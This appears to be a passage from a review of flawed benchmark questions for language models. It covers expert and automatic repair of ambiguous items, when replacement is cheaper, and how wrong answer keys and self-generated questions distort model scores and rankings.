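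The rewritten question may still be a fair repair. "Kind of laser" could refer to the wavelength, the material or the use, so the rewrite had to specify one. A solver who had already understood it as a question about wavelength would learn very little from the new wording. But a model given the original question and the context could not tell which meaning the answer key was based on. Part of the rewritten question's 13.5-point advantage over the original with context must therefore come from the rewriting model's knowledge of the key.

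Anyone repairing a benchmark question has to know the answer key, or at least the interpretation it assumes. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether to add "population" or "sample" to the covariance question. This objection is more serious for the use Majurski and Matuszek mainly have in mind, clarifying what people type into a search system, because nobody has the correct answer in advance.

For benchmark repair, the filters most need to remove hints. They will probably catch a rewritten question that contains its answer or has moved to another subject, but they are less likely to catch one that only narrows the possible answers. A judge could easily give a 1 both to a question that allows any description of a laser and to one that allows only a handful of wavelength bands. The judge is also the model that prepared the context, and is closely related to the model that rewrote the questions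 for the HLE result, so it may miss the same hints. The filter removes only questions that one model rates as giving more away, and most models scored higher on the remaining questions, although Majurski and Matuszek describe the filtered benchmark as "strictly more difficult".

They also checked that the context didn't contain answers, by showing that placing it before the original question didn't consistently help models. That check doesn't cover any hints that the rewritten question picked up from the answer in the rewriting prompt.

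In another experiment, the answering model had to use the same context to rewrite the question before answering it, and the gain disappeared. Majurski and Matuszek conclude that rewriting and answering must be separate steps. But the answering model presumably couldn't be shown the correct answer, so the gain may have disappeared because the model rewriting the question no longer knew that answer.

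Two further experiments would separate the effect of clarification from the effect of hints. The researchers could give the rewriting model the intended assumption instead of the correct answer, for example "the data are the whole population" instead of "1.25". They could also rewrite questions that experts had already judged clear. If scores rose as much on those as on the flawed questions, most of the gain would come from hints.

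### How experts repaired Humanity's Last Exam

People wrote the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, and people also led the repair in HLE-Verified, the audit that changed the answer to the speculative decoding question. Zhai and colleagues kept 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and set aside 689 as uncertain.

Their 19 defect categories distinguish ambiguous wording, which is a "semantic error", from "missing information". A question has missing information if it omits a condition it needs to have a solution, or to have only one. But the definition of semantic error also includes underspecified questions, so the covariance question could go in either category.

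For each question that seemed repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections. They corrected the question first, then the worked solution, then the answer, and noted what they had changed. If a repair would have substantially changed what the question tests, they marked the question as non-repairable. Language models generated further proposals. In-house experts then chose among the proposals or combined them, making as few edits as possible, and moved any question that was still doubtful to the uncertain group.

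These rules would have excluded the rewritten barge question, which tests something else. They don't require checking whether an added condition gives away the answer, although the preference for small edits should help.

Seven models answered both the original and revised questions. On questions with a new wording or answer key, their scores rose by 30 to 40 percentage points. GPT-5.2 went from 14% to 52%, for example, and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 8% to 47%. On the whole text-only test, scores rose by about 8 to 12 points. Comparing these gains suggests that about a quarter of the text-only questions had a new wording or answer key. Many of the other revisions changed only the published explanation, which doesn't affect scores.

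Wrong answer keys were a larger problem than missing assumptions, so the 30 to 40 points don't measure the effect of missing assumptions. Among the questions that failed the first check, most had valid wording but only about half had a valid answer. In the revised group, a plainly incorrect answer was the most common answer defect in every subject, at roughly 70% to 97%. Missing information wasn't the most common wording defect in any of the five subjects. In computer science, 95% of the wording defects were errors in formatting or notation, so missing information accounted for at most 5%.

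The published examples fit this pattern. Zhai and colleagues describe six repairs in detail and class none of them as ambiguous wording or missing information in the question. Five involved a wrong answer. One of the six is labelled "missing prerequisite", but the gap was in the solution. The question, about combining two database tables, ruled out storing intermediate results, and the original solution did not account for this.

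A model that is strong in the subject scores close to zero on questions with wrong keys, so correcting the keys can raise its score greatly without adding anything to the questions. GPT-5.2 scored 52% on the revised questions, higher than its score on the remaining questions, which works out at about 40%. One likely reason is that HLE's makers accepted only questions that leading models had failed, so easy questions could get in if their keys were wrong. The models' suggestions may also have shifted some of the new keys towards answers that models tend to give.

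On questions with faulty wording, the models' average stated confidence rose by about 2 to 11 percentage points after the repair. This is the closest result to a measure of the effect of better wording, but models can become more confident without becoming more accurate, and Zhai and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for these questions.

The gain probably also excludes the effect of fixing many missing assumptions, because nobody repaired the 689 questions that the experts labelled uncertain. Zhai and colleagues attribute this uncertainty mostly to unstated assumptions, unclear notation, incomplete derivations and reliance on implicit conventions. Among the questions that failed the first check, the experts could confirm the wording of over 92% in mathematics and in biology and medicine, but only 30% in physics and 22% to 27% in engineering and the humanities. They labelled most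 of the rest in those fields uncertain.

### Automatic revision of generated questions

AA-Omniscience is a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. GPT-5 generated, filtered and revised the test's 6,000 questions from published sources on 42 topics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Each question must have one correct answer and include all the context it needs, such as a software version number. It must not depend on a particular source, except in fields like law, where experts are expected to know specific texts.

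They give two examples of revision and two of removal:

| Question before revision | After revision |
|---|---|
| Which contract-law case dealt with remoteness of damage? | In contract law, which 2020 case from the Privy Council dealt with remoteness of damage? |
| Which error does the super.prop example produce? | Which type of JavaScript error does a programmer get by applying the delete operator to super.prop? |
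| How much would the Bingham Canyon mine produce at full capacity if copper cost 70 cents a pound? | Removed |
| On what date did someone last modify the Python 3.13 documentation? | Removed |

(The table paraphrases all the questions.)

Remoteness of damage is the rule that limits which losses a party can claim after a broken contract. Many cases have addressed it, and most lawyers would think first of *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854). The revised question adds a court and a year, which rule out that case without hinting at the right one. This is a good repair as long as the court decided only one case on remoteness that year.

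Like the SQuAD question about "the game", the original JavaScript question depended on its source, which contained an example the question didn't describe. The revised question states what the example did, but a programmer still has to know which error results.

The copper question is harder to repair. The answer depends on when somebody made the estimate and what they assumed about the mine. A developer could name the report the estimate came from, but then only someone who remembered the report could answer. The relapse question from the hospital report has the same problem. Adding the country, age group and years would leave one answer, but the question would then test whether a model had memorised one study. The Python question has a definite answer at any given moment, but it isn't worth asking.

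Another question in the set asks for the energy content of coal coke. It specifies that the coke comes from bituminous coal and that the answer should be in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. None of these details helps a solver who doesn't know the number.

Jackson and colleagues don't report how many questions GPT-5 revised or removed, or how many of the revised ones experts found sound. They acknowledge that using GPT-5 for every step may favour related models. An assumption that GPT-5 makes by default could also remain unstated after all three steps. The examples show that a model can write good repairs, but they don't show how reliably it finds the questions that need them.

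### When to repair and when to replace

A developer can usually generate a replacement for a flawed question cheaply. The textbook problems described earlier cost about 28 cents each to generate, but an expert needed about 24 minutes to check each one. It is therefore more useful to compare repair and replacement by the expert time each takes per sound question.

Let $c$ be the time needed to check a question, $p$ the share of new questions that are flawed, $t$ the time needed to write a repair and $w$ the chance that the repair works. Ignoring the small generation cost, the expected times are

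$$\text{replace: } \frac{c}{1-p}, \qquad \text{repair and check again: } \frac{t+c}{w}.$$

The second formula assumes that each failed repair leads to another attempt of the same kind. With $c = 24$ minutes and $p = 10\%$, a sound replacement takes about 27 minutes. If a repair takes 5 minutes to write and works 80% of the time, a sound repaired question takes about 36 minutes. Even if repairs always worked, they would save time only if each took less than 3 minutes to write.

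A repaired question needs a new reviewer, because someone who already knows the intended reading easily overlooks a gap. The new reviewer has to start from the beginning, so the first expert's familiarity with the question doesn't make the second check quicker.

Rewriting a flawed question may also fail to repair it, because rewriting often adds new errors. Balepur and colleagues found this with BenchMarker, and it also happened in KLEAR.

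Replacing an ordinary generated question is therefore usually better than repairing it. Replacement is the only sensible choice if the missing condition gives away the answer, if the answer key is wrong under every reasonable reading, or if the repaired question would test only whether someone remembers the source.

Repair makes more sense when good questions are scarce. *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a test of knowledge of classical Islamic scholarship, deleted no questions. Experts reviewed 462 suspicious questions and found that 112 needed correction. They reworded 82 of these because the wording was ambiguous, the scope was unclear or the question relied on unstated context. Spending an hour on repair may also be worthwhile when an expert took days to devise the question.

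A single note can also repair many questions that lack the same assumption. For example, stating that a test applies American law could fix many of MMLU's law questions without pointing to any particular answer. PubHealthBench already includes a similar note about the authority and date of its guidance.

Discarding questions can change what a benchmark covers. Zhai and colleagues argue that including a flawed question distorts comparisons, while excluding a sound one mostly just reduces coverage. That is a good reason to exclude doubtful questions, but in their own audit, dropping every uncertain question would remove a far larger share of the physics, engineering and humanities questions than of the mathematics questions. When questions are generated, a developer can largely avoid this imbalance by replacing each discarded question with one on the same topic and of similar difficulty, preferably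 from the same source.

The choice is different after a benchmark is released, because models have already answered its questions. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) distinguish between correcting a key and adding information to a question. A developer can regrade the old answers if only the key or the grading software changes, but every model has to answer again if the question changes.

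One example asks for the total cost of a flight under an airline's baggage rules. The rules give two bags a complimentary allowance but don't specify which ones. Applying it to bags 2 and 3 gives a total of $1,019. Applying it to bags 2 and 5 gives $949, because bag 5 is heavy and the allowance raises its weight limit. The answer key uses $949. Adding "choose the cheapest arrangement" is a fair repair, since the solver still has to work out which bags to choose. But a model that answered $1,019 to the original question didn't break any stated rule, and that answer doesn't show whether it would have found the cheapest arrangement if asked to.

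The audit *GAIA-Verified*, from July 2026, avoids this problem by never rewriting a question. It checked 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of AI assistants that can search the web, and found 27 defective. The auditor corrected the answer key for 9 and removed the other 18. Many had gone out of date because web pages had changed or disappeared. Adding a date would make such a question precise, but an assistant still couldn't search the web as it was on that day.

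This policy keeps old answers usable but makes the test smaller. Xiao and Cai recommend that anyone who removes questions report both the original number and the number that remain, because a score on 147 tasks and a score on 165 come from different tests.

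## What do flawed questions do to scores and rankings?

A flawed question doesn't always cost a model a point. The model may match the key by luck, or because it reads the question the way the writer did. Let $f$ be the share of flawed questions in a benchmark, $a$ a model's accuracy on the sound questions, and $g$ the rate at which it matches the key on the flawed ones. Its observed score is

$$S = (1-f)a + fg.$$

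A model that answers every sound question correctly has $a = 1$ and scores $1 - f(1-g)$, which is the ceiling. At the 5.5% flaw rate found in PubHealthBench, the ceiling is 96.7% if the model matches 40% of the flawed keys ($g = 0.4$), the 97% mentioned earlier if it matches half, and 98.4% if it matches 70%.

### A weaker model can come out ahead

Suppose 5.5% of the questions are flawed and two models take the test:

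| | Sound questions ($a$) | Flawed questions ($g$) | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92% | 40% | 89.1% |
| Model B | 91% | 70% | 89.8% |

Model B scores higher overall, even though model A is better on the questions that have one correct answer. In a benchmark of 2,000 questions, A gets about 19 more of those questions right, but B matches the answer key on 33 more of the flawed questions.

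In general, B overtakes A when

$$g_B - g_A > \frac{1-f}{f}\,(a_A - a_B).$$

At a flaw rate of 5.5%, the fraction is about 17, so a model that leads by one point on the sound questions also leads overall unless the other model scores more than 17 points higher on the flawed ones. Differences that large are realistic, since the models tested on PubHealthBench matched between 26% and 79% of the flawed answer keys, although there were only about 42 of these.

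A gap of 0.7 points could also be due to chance in a benchmark of 2,000 questions. More questions of the same kind would reduce the role of chance but not remove the reversal, because $f$ and the two values of $g$ would stay the same.

### Why one model matches more flawed keys than another

Ability explains some of the differences in $g$. Strong models are better at narrowing the options to two, but less likely to match an answer key that is wrong.

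Models of equal ability can also score differently because one shares the question writer's defaults, such as dividing by 4 in the covariance question. The model that wrote the question is the most likely to share those defaults.

In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write benchmarks and then take them. They divided each model's score by the average score of a group of reference models, and compared this ratio with the model's ratio on a benchmark written by people. On average, a model's ratio was 0.103 higher on its own mathematics questions and 0.058 higher on its own language-understanding questions. If the reference models average 60%, a ratio 0.103 higher means a score about 6 percentage points higher.

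To find out where the advantage came from, they changed one part at a time. When a model supplied only the answer keys for questions that people had written, its ratio rose by 0.092 in mathematics and 0.055 in language understanding. Having it rephrase the questions, or choose their subject matter, added between 0.006 and 0.025. Yuan and colleagues attribute 67% and 80% of the self-bias to wrong keys that the model repeats when it answers. (These are shares of the three effects added together, and the sum is larger than the total self-bias, so the effects must overlap.)

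The experiment concerned wrong keys in general, but the same mechanism applies to a missing assumption. Suppose model X divides by 4 in 90% of its attempts at the covariance question, and model Y does so in 30%. If X writes the key, X later matches it 82% of the time ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$) and Y matches it 34% of the time. If Y writes the key, Y matches it 58% of the time and X matches it 34% of the time.

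Yuan and colleagues prove that models do at least as well, on average, with their own answer keys as with those of a model picked at random from the group. The advantage grows with the squared differences between the models' answer probabilities, and it disappears if all the models have the same defaults. The proof covers only the average, so an individual model can still do better with another model's keys. For example, a model that divides by 4 in 60% of its attempts would match X's keys 58% of the time and its own only 52%.

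Self-bias can be strong enough to decide a ranking. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, found that each model ranked itself first when it both wrote the test and graded the answers, mainly in machine translation. Part of this bias came from the grading, so the result is weaker evidence about the questions. Pooling questions from several models removes most of the bias. In mathematics, pooling cut the self-bias in *Silencer* from 0.100 to 0.022, after smaller fixes had already been made to the individual questions. But a pool still favours whichever interpretation of a question most of the contributing models prefer.

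### A reversal in real data

Language researchers have a test in which a system must pick the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, scored the same answers to 4,861 items against three versions of the key. SANDWiCH is a specialised system trained for this task:

| Key | SANDWiCH | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.6% | 85.4% |
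| Corrected in 2022 | 86.1% | 91.8% |
| Corrected again in 2026 | 85.2% | 95.6% |

SANDWiCH outscores GPT-5.5 on the original answer key but trails it by more than ten points on the latest one. The 2026 correction changed 211 labels. Judging by the rounded scores, GPT-5.5 matched the new label about 185 more times than the old one, while SANDWiCH matched the old label about 44 more times than the new one.

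This last step favours GPT-5.5, because professional lexicographers reviewed only items on which at least six of eight GPT-5.5 variants disagreed with the existing label. But the order had already reversed with the 2022 correction, years before GPT-5.5 existed. Claude Fable 5, which was released after the items were selected, also gained 3.3 points from the 2026 correction.

The specialised systems probably match more of the bad labels because they learned from a corpus with similar errors. When Philippov and colleagues relabelled that corpus and retrained three older systems on it, the systems' scores rose by several points on tests whose labels had not changed. Of eleven systems, only SANDWiCH scored lower after the test labels were corrected, so a full reversal is not typical. Most of the errors were wrong labels rather than missing assumptions.

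### Do ambiguous questions make a model's answers unstable?

If models picked a reading at random each time, the effect of ambiguity would partly average out over many questions. Ambiguous questions would also be easy to find, because a small disturbance should flip the answer. *The Illusion of Robustness*, the source of the covariance example, tests this.

Zhang and colleagues took 1,690 questions from MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA Verified (a test of factual recall). Three models (Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5 and GPT-4.1) independently flagged questions that were ambiguous or lacked necessary information. The researchers limited the models to little or no reasoning to keep them from overanalyzing the wording.

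| Models that flagged the question | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| One | 25.2% |
| Two | 11.6% |
| All three | 5.3% |

The apparent flaw rate is 42% if one flag is enough and 5% if all three models must agree. On average, each model flagged about 21% of the questions. Independent judges with that average would all flag the same question at most 1% of the time, so the models were responding to some of the same things. But their chance-corrected agreement is only about 0.27. No experts checked the flags, so neither 5% nor 42% is a measured flaw rate.

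In the main experiment, GPT-5.4 answered every question 20 times on its own and 20 times with about 10,000 tokens (word fragments) of nonsense words placed before it. With the added text, the model's overall accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell by 2.1 points, but its accuracy on individual questions changed by an average of 4.6 points, up or down, after a correction for random variation. On the 10% of questions with the largest drops, accuracy fell by 26 points.

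The number of flags did not predict whether accuracy on a question rose or fell, or by how much. Both correlations were close to zero. GPT-5.4's inconsistency without the added text modestly predicted the size of the change (a correlation of 0.21) but not its direction.

One explanation is that a model interprets most ambiguous questions consistently, and random text doesn't change its interpretation. In that case, $g$ is a fairly stable property of the model, and its effect on the score won't average out over repeated runs. The flags may also have been too inaccurate to show a relationship. The researchers measured only whether answers were correct, so a switch between two readings that both differ from the key would count as no change.

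Some evidence suggests that the added pseudo-words changed how GPT-5.4 read questions. GPT-5.5 classified the errors on questions where accuracy changed by more than 20 points. In one category of error, GPT-5.4 solved a different problem from the one posed, for example by adding or relaxing a constraint. On Humanity's Last Exam, this category made up 31% of the errors that the pseudo-words removed and 19% of those they introduced. GPT-5.5 was told to treat the answer key as correct, so it could easily have put defensible readings that differed from the key in this category.

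### Do generated benchmarks rank models correctly?

The best evidence for generated benchmarks is that they often rank models in much the same order as human-written ones. Majurski and Matuszek had models write questions from passages in existing datasets, then compared scores on these with scores on the rewritten human questions, such as the one about Super Bowl 50, for the same passages.

For multiple-choice questions pooled from five models, the rank correlation was 0.91. This measure is 1 if both benchmarks give the same order. For $n$ models, with $d_i$ as the difference between model $i$'s two ranks, it is

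$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The correlation between the accuracies themselves was 0.74 across all combinations of model and dataset. This correlation would be the same if every score on the generated questions were ten points higher, so even a perfect correlation would not mean that the scores were equal.

Open-ended questions did worse, with a rank correlation of 0.61. Part of the difference may be because multiple-choice options can supply information that the question leaves out, but another model also had to grade the open-ended answers. The rank correlation also varied with the model that wrote the questions. For multiple-choice questions, it was 0.92 with Llama 4 Maverick and only 0.25 with the small Llama 3.2 3B. GPT-4.1 mini wrote questions so detailed that nearly every model scored close to 100%, but the rank correlation was still 0.75.

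In a further test, the researchers used textbooks to recreate six subjects from MMLU-Pro. Model rankings on the two versions had a correlation of 0.83, and accuracies had a correlation of 0.78. The researchers then checked 120 of the generated questions by hand and judged 9 of them, or 7.5%, to be badly formed or wrongly answered. The problem was mostly missing context rather than bad science, as about five of the nine relied on information in the textbook passage that the question didn't repeat. A benchmark can therefore rank models reasonably well even if some of its questions leave out necessary information, a flaw that this kind of generation tends to produce.

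### Is a correct ranking enough?

Majurski and Matuszek consider the order of models more important than their exact scores, because someone choosing between models mostly needs to know which is better. If flawed questions lowered every model's score by the same number of points, removing them would take many hours of expert work without changing any decision. The score formula supports this, because when $g$ is equal for all models, the one with the higher $a$ always has the higher score.

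Several studies have found stable rankings despite many errors. YourBench's recreation of MMLU subjects kept eight models in their original order. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety test covering many countries, reports 1,000 simulations in which grading labels were flipped at random, and the average rank correlation with the original order stayed between 0.93 and 0.98. But random flips affect all models about equally, and *XL-SafetyBench* notes that this analysis doesn't rule out systematic bias. A missing assumption causes systematic bias because it favours models that interpret the question as its writer did.

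A high rank correlation is also weak evidence that a benchmark orders close rivals correctly. The published value of 0.91 fits a comparison of 13 models, from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-4.1. Suppose a benchmark swapped the first and second of 13 models, the third and fourth, and so on down to the eleventh and twelfth. The squared differences in rank would add up to 12, so the rank correlation would still be 0.97.

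The spread of the models' accuracies matters even more. If 13 models' accuracies on sound questions are spaced evenly from 40% to 90%, neighbours are about 4 points apart. At a flaw rate of 5.5%, two neighbours swap places only if the weaker one scores over 70 points higher on the flawed questions, which will almost never happen. If the accuracies are instead spaced evenly from 90% to 93%, a lead of just over 4 points on the flawed questions is enough. The same benchmark could therefore rank the first group almost perfectly and the second nearly arbitrarily. Majurski and Matuszek write that their method is not yet suitable for the most capable models.

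The top models in a ranking usually have similar scores, and removing questions with writing errors was enough to reorder them in the audit by Balepur and colleagues. According to Land and Bikel, questions whose answer depends on a convention may be usable for training, where errors average out over many examples, but they are poor benchmark questions because each label counts as the truth.

Scores can be far too low even when the ranking is perfectly stable. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), an audit of image-recognition benchmarks, accepting the corrected labels raised the best model's accuracy by 10.5 points on a sample of difficult images. The original and corrected rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.90, so only about one in 20 pairs of models changed order. HLE-Verified's corrections raised scores by a similar amount.

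FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems written by human experts, is a more extreme case. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones. According to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a summary by a marketing agency, scores rose for all models and rankings stayed mostly the same.

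We would expect this if no model could match a wrong key. A FrontierMath answer is hard to match by accident, so $g$ was probably near zero for every model. Models can differ much more on a question with two defensible readings, since one model might match the key almost always and another almost never.

Absolute scores matter when a decision depends on a threshold. Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that scores at least 90% on a test of dangerous knowledge. Model A from the first table answers 92% of the sound questions correctly but scores 89.1% overall, so the developer doesn't have to apply the safeguards. Model B, which answers slightly fewer of the sound questions correctly, also scores just below 90%. Ranking the two models correctly doesn't help the developer determine whether either is dangerous.

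### The harm grows near the ceiling

As models improve, they make fewer real mistakes, but the flawed questions remain. The share of a model's lost points that comes from flawed questions is

$$\frac{f(1-g)}{(1-f)(1-a)+f(1-g)}.$$

With a flaw rate of 5.5% and $g$ at one half, this gives:

| Accuracy on sound questions | Observed score | Lost points due to flawed questions |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 59.5% | 7% |
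| 90% | 87.8% | 23% |
| 97% | 94.4% | 49% |
| 99% | 96.3% | 74% |

At 60% accuracy, a model's errors mostly show a developer where the model is weak, but at 99%, three quarters of the errors come from flawed questions. The true differences between leading models also shrink to a point or less, so smaller differences in $g$ can reverse their ranking.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned up samples from 15 older benchmarks on which models already scored highly. They inspected every question that at least one of several leading models got wrong. On most of the benchmarks, more than half of the models' failures came from faulty questions or answer keys.

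The faulty questions also hid real failures. Developers tend to retire a benchmark once scores reach 90% to 95%, assuming the remaining errors are noise. On most of the tests, however, no model got a perfect score even after the cleanup. One question described someone who stirred coffee with a pen, "because it got full of ink", and asked what "it" was. Most models of early 2025 answered the pen instead of the coffee. On one type of question, several models named the first of two events more than 85% of the time when asked which came second.

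One audit suggests how many flawed questions a difficulty filter like those described earlier can keep. For *MMGist* (2026), a benchmark assembled from 18 existing tests with images, researchers ran 12 models on 23,250 items. On 695 of these, every model answered incorrectly, and a manual check found 27.8% of those defective. That is about 193 items, or less than 1% of the full 23,250.

### When wrong answers carry a penalty

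Some tests discourage guessing by subtracting points for a wrong answer and giving zero for declining to answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses $\lambda$ points. A model that always answers then averages $S - \lambda(1-S)$ points per question. If every model always answers, the penalty lowers the ceiling but doesn't change the ranking. With $\lambda = 1$, a flaw rate of 5.5% and $g$ at one half, a model with perfect knowledge gets 94.5% of the available points, compared with 97% without the penalty.

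The ranking can change when some models decline to answer. Suppose the keyed answer to the covariance question is 1.25, one model answers 1.67, and another declines because the question doesn't specify the divisor. Under ordinary scoring, both get zero. With the penalty for wrong answers, the first model loses a point even though its answer is correct under the sample formula. A third model that divides by 4 without noticing the ambiguity gains a point.

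If a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses $\lambda$ points, and a share $r$ of question writers would use the same reading of an ambiguous question as the model, answering scores $r - \lambda(1-r)$ on average. This is positive only when $r$ exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. For $\lambda = 1$ the threshold is one half, so a model that can answer correctly under either of two readings gains nothing on average from answering when writers are evenly split between them. It scores higher by predicting which reading the writer used, which the question is not meant to test.

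Flawed questions do more damage when a test uses wrong answers to measure honesty or reliability. Suppose 55 of 1,000 questions are flawed. A model answers 900 of the 945 sound questions correctly and declines the other 45. It gives defensible answers to all 55 flawed questions, but 28 of those answers differ from the answer key. A common way to measure overconfidence is to take the questions a model didn't answer correctly and calculate the share it answered instead of declining. Here that is 28 out of 73, or 38%, even though every answer the model gave was defensible.
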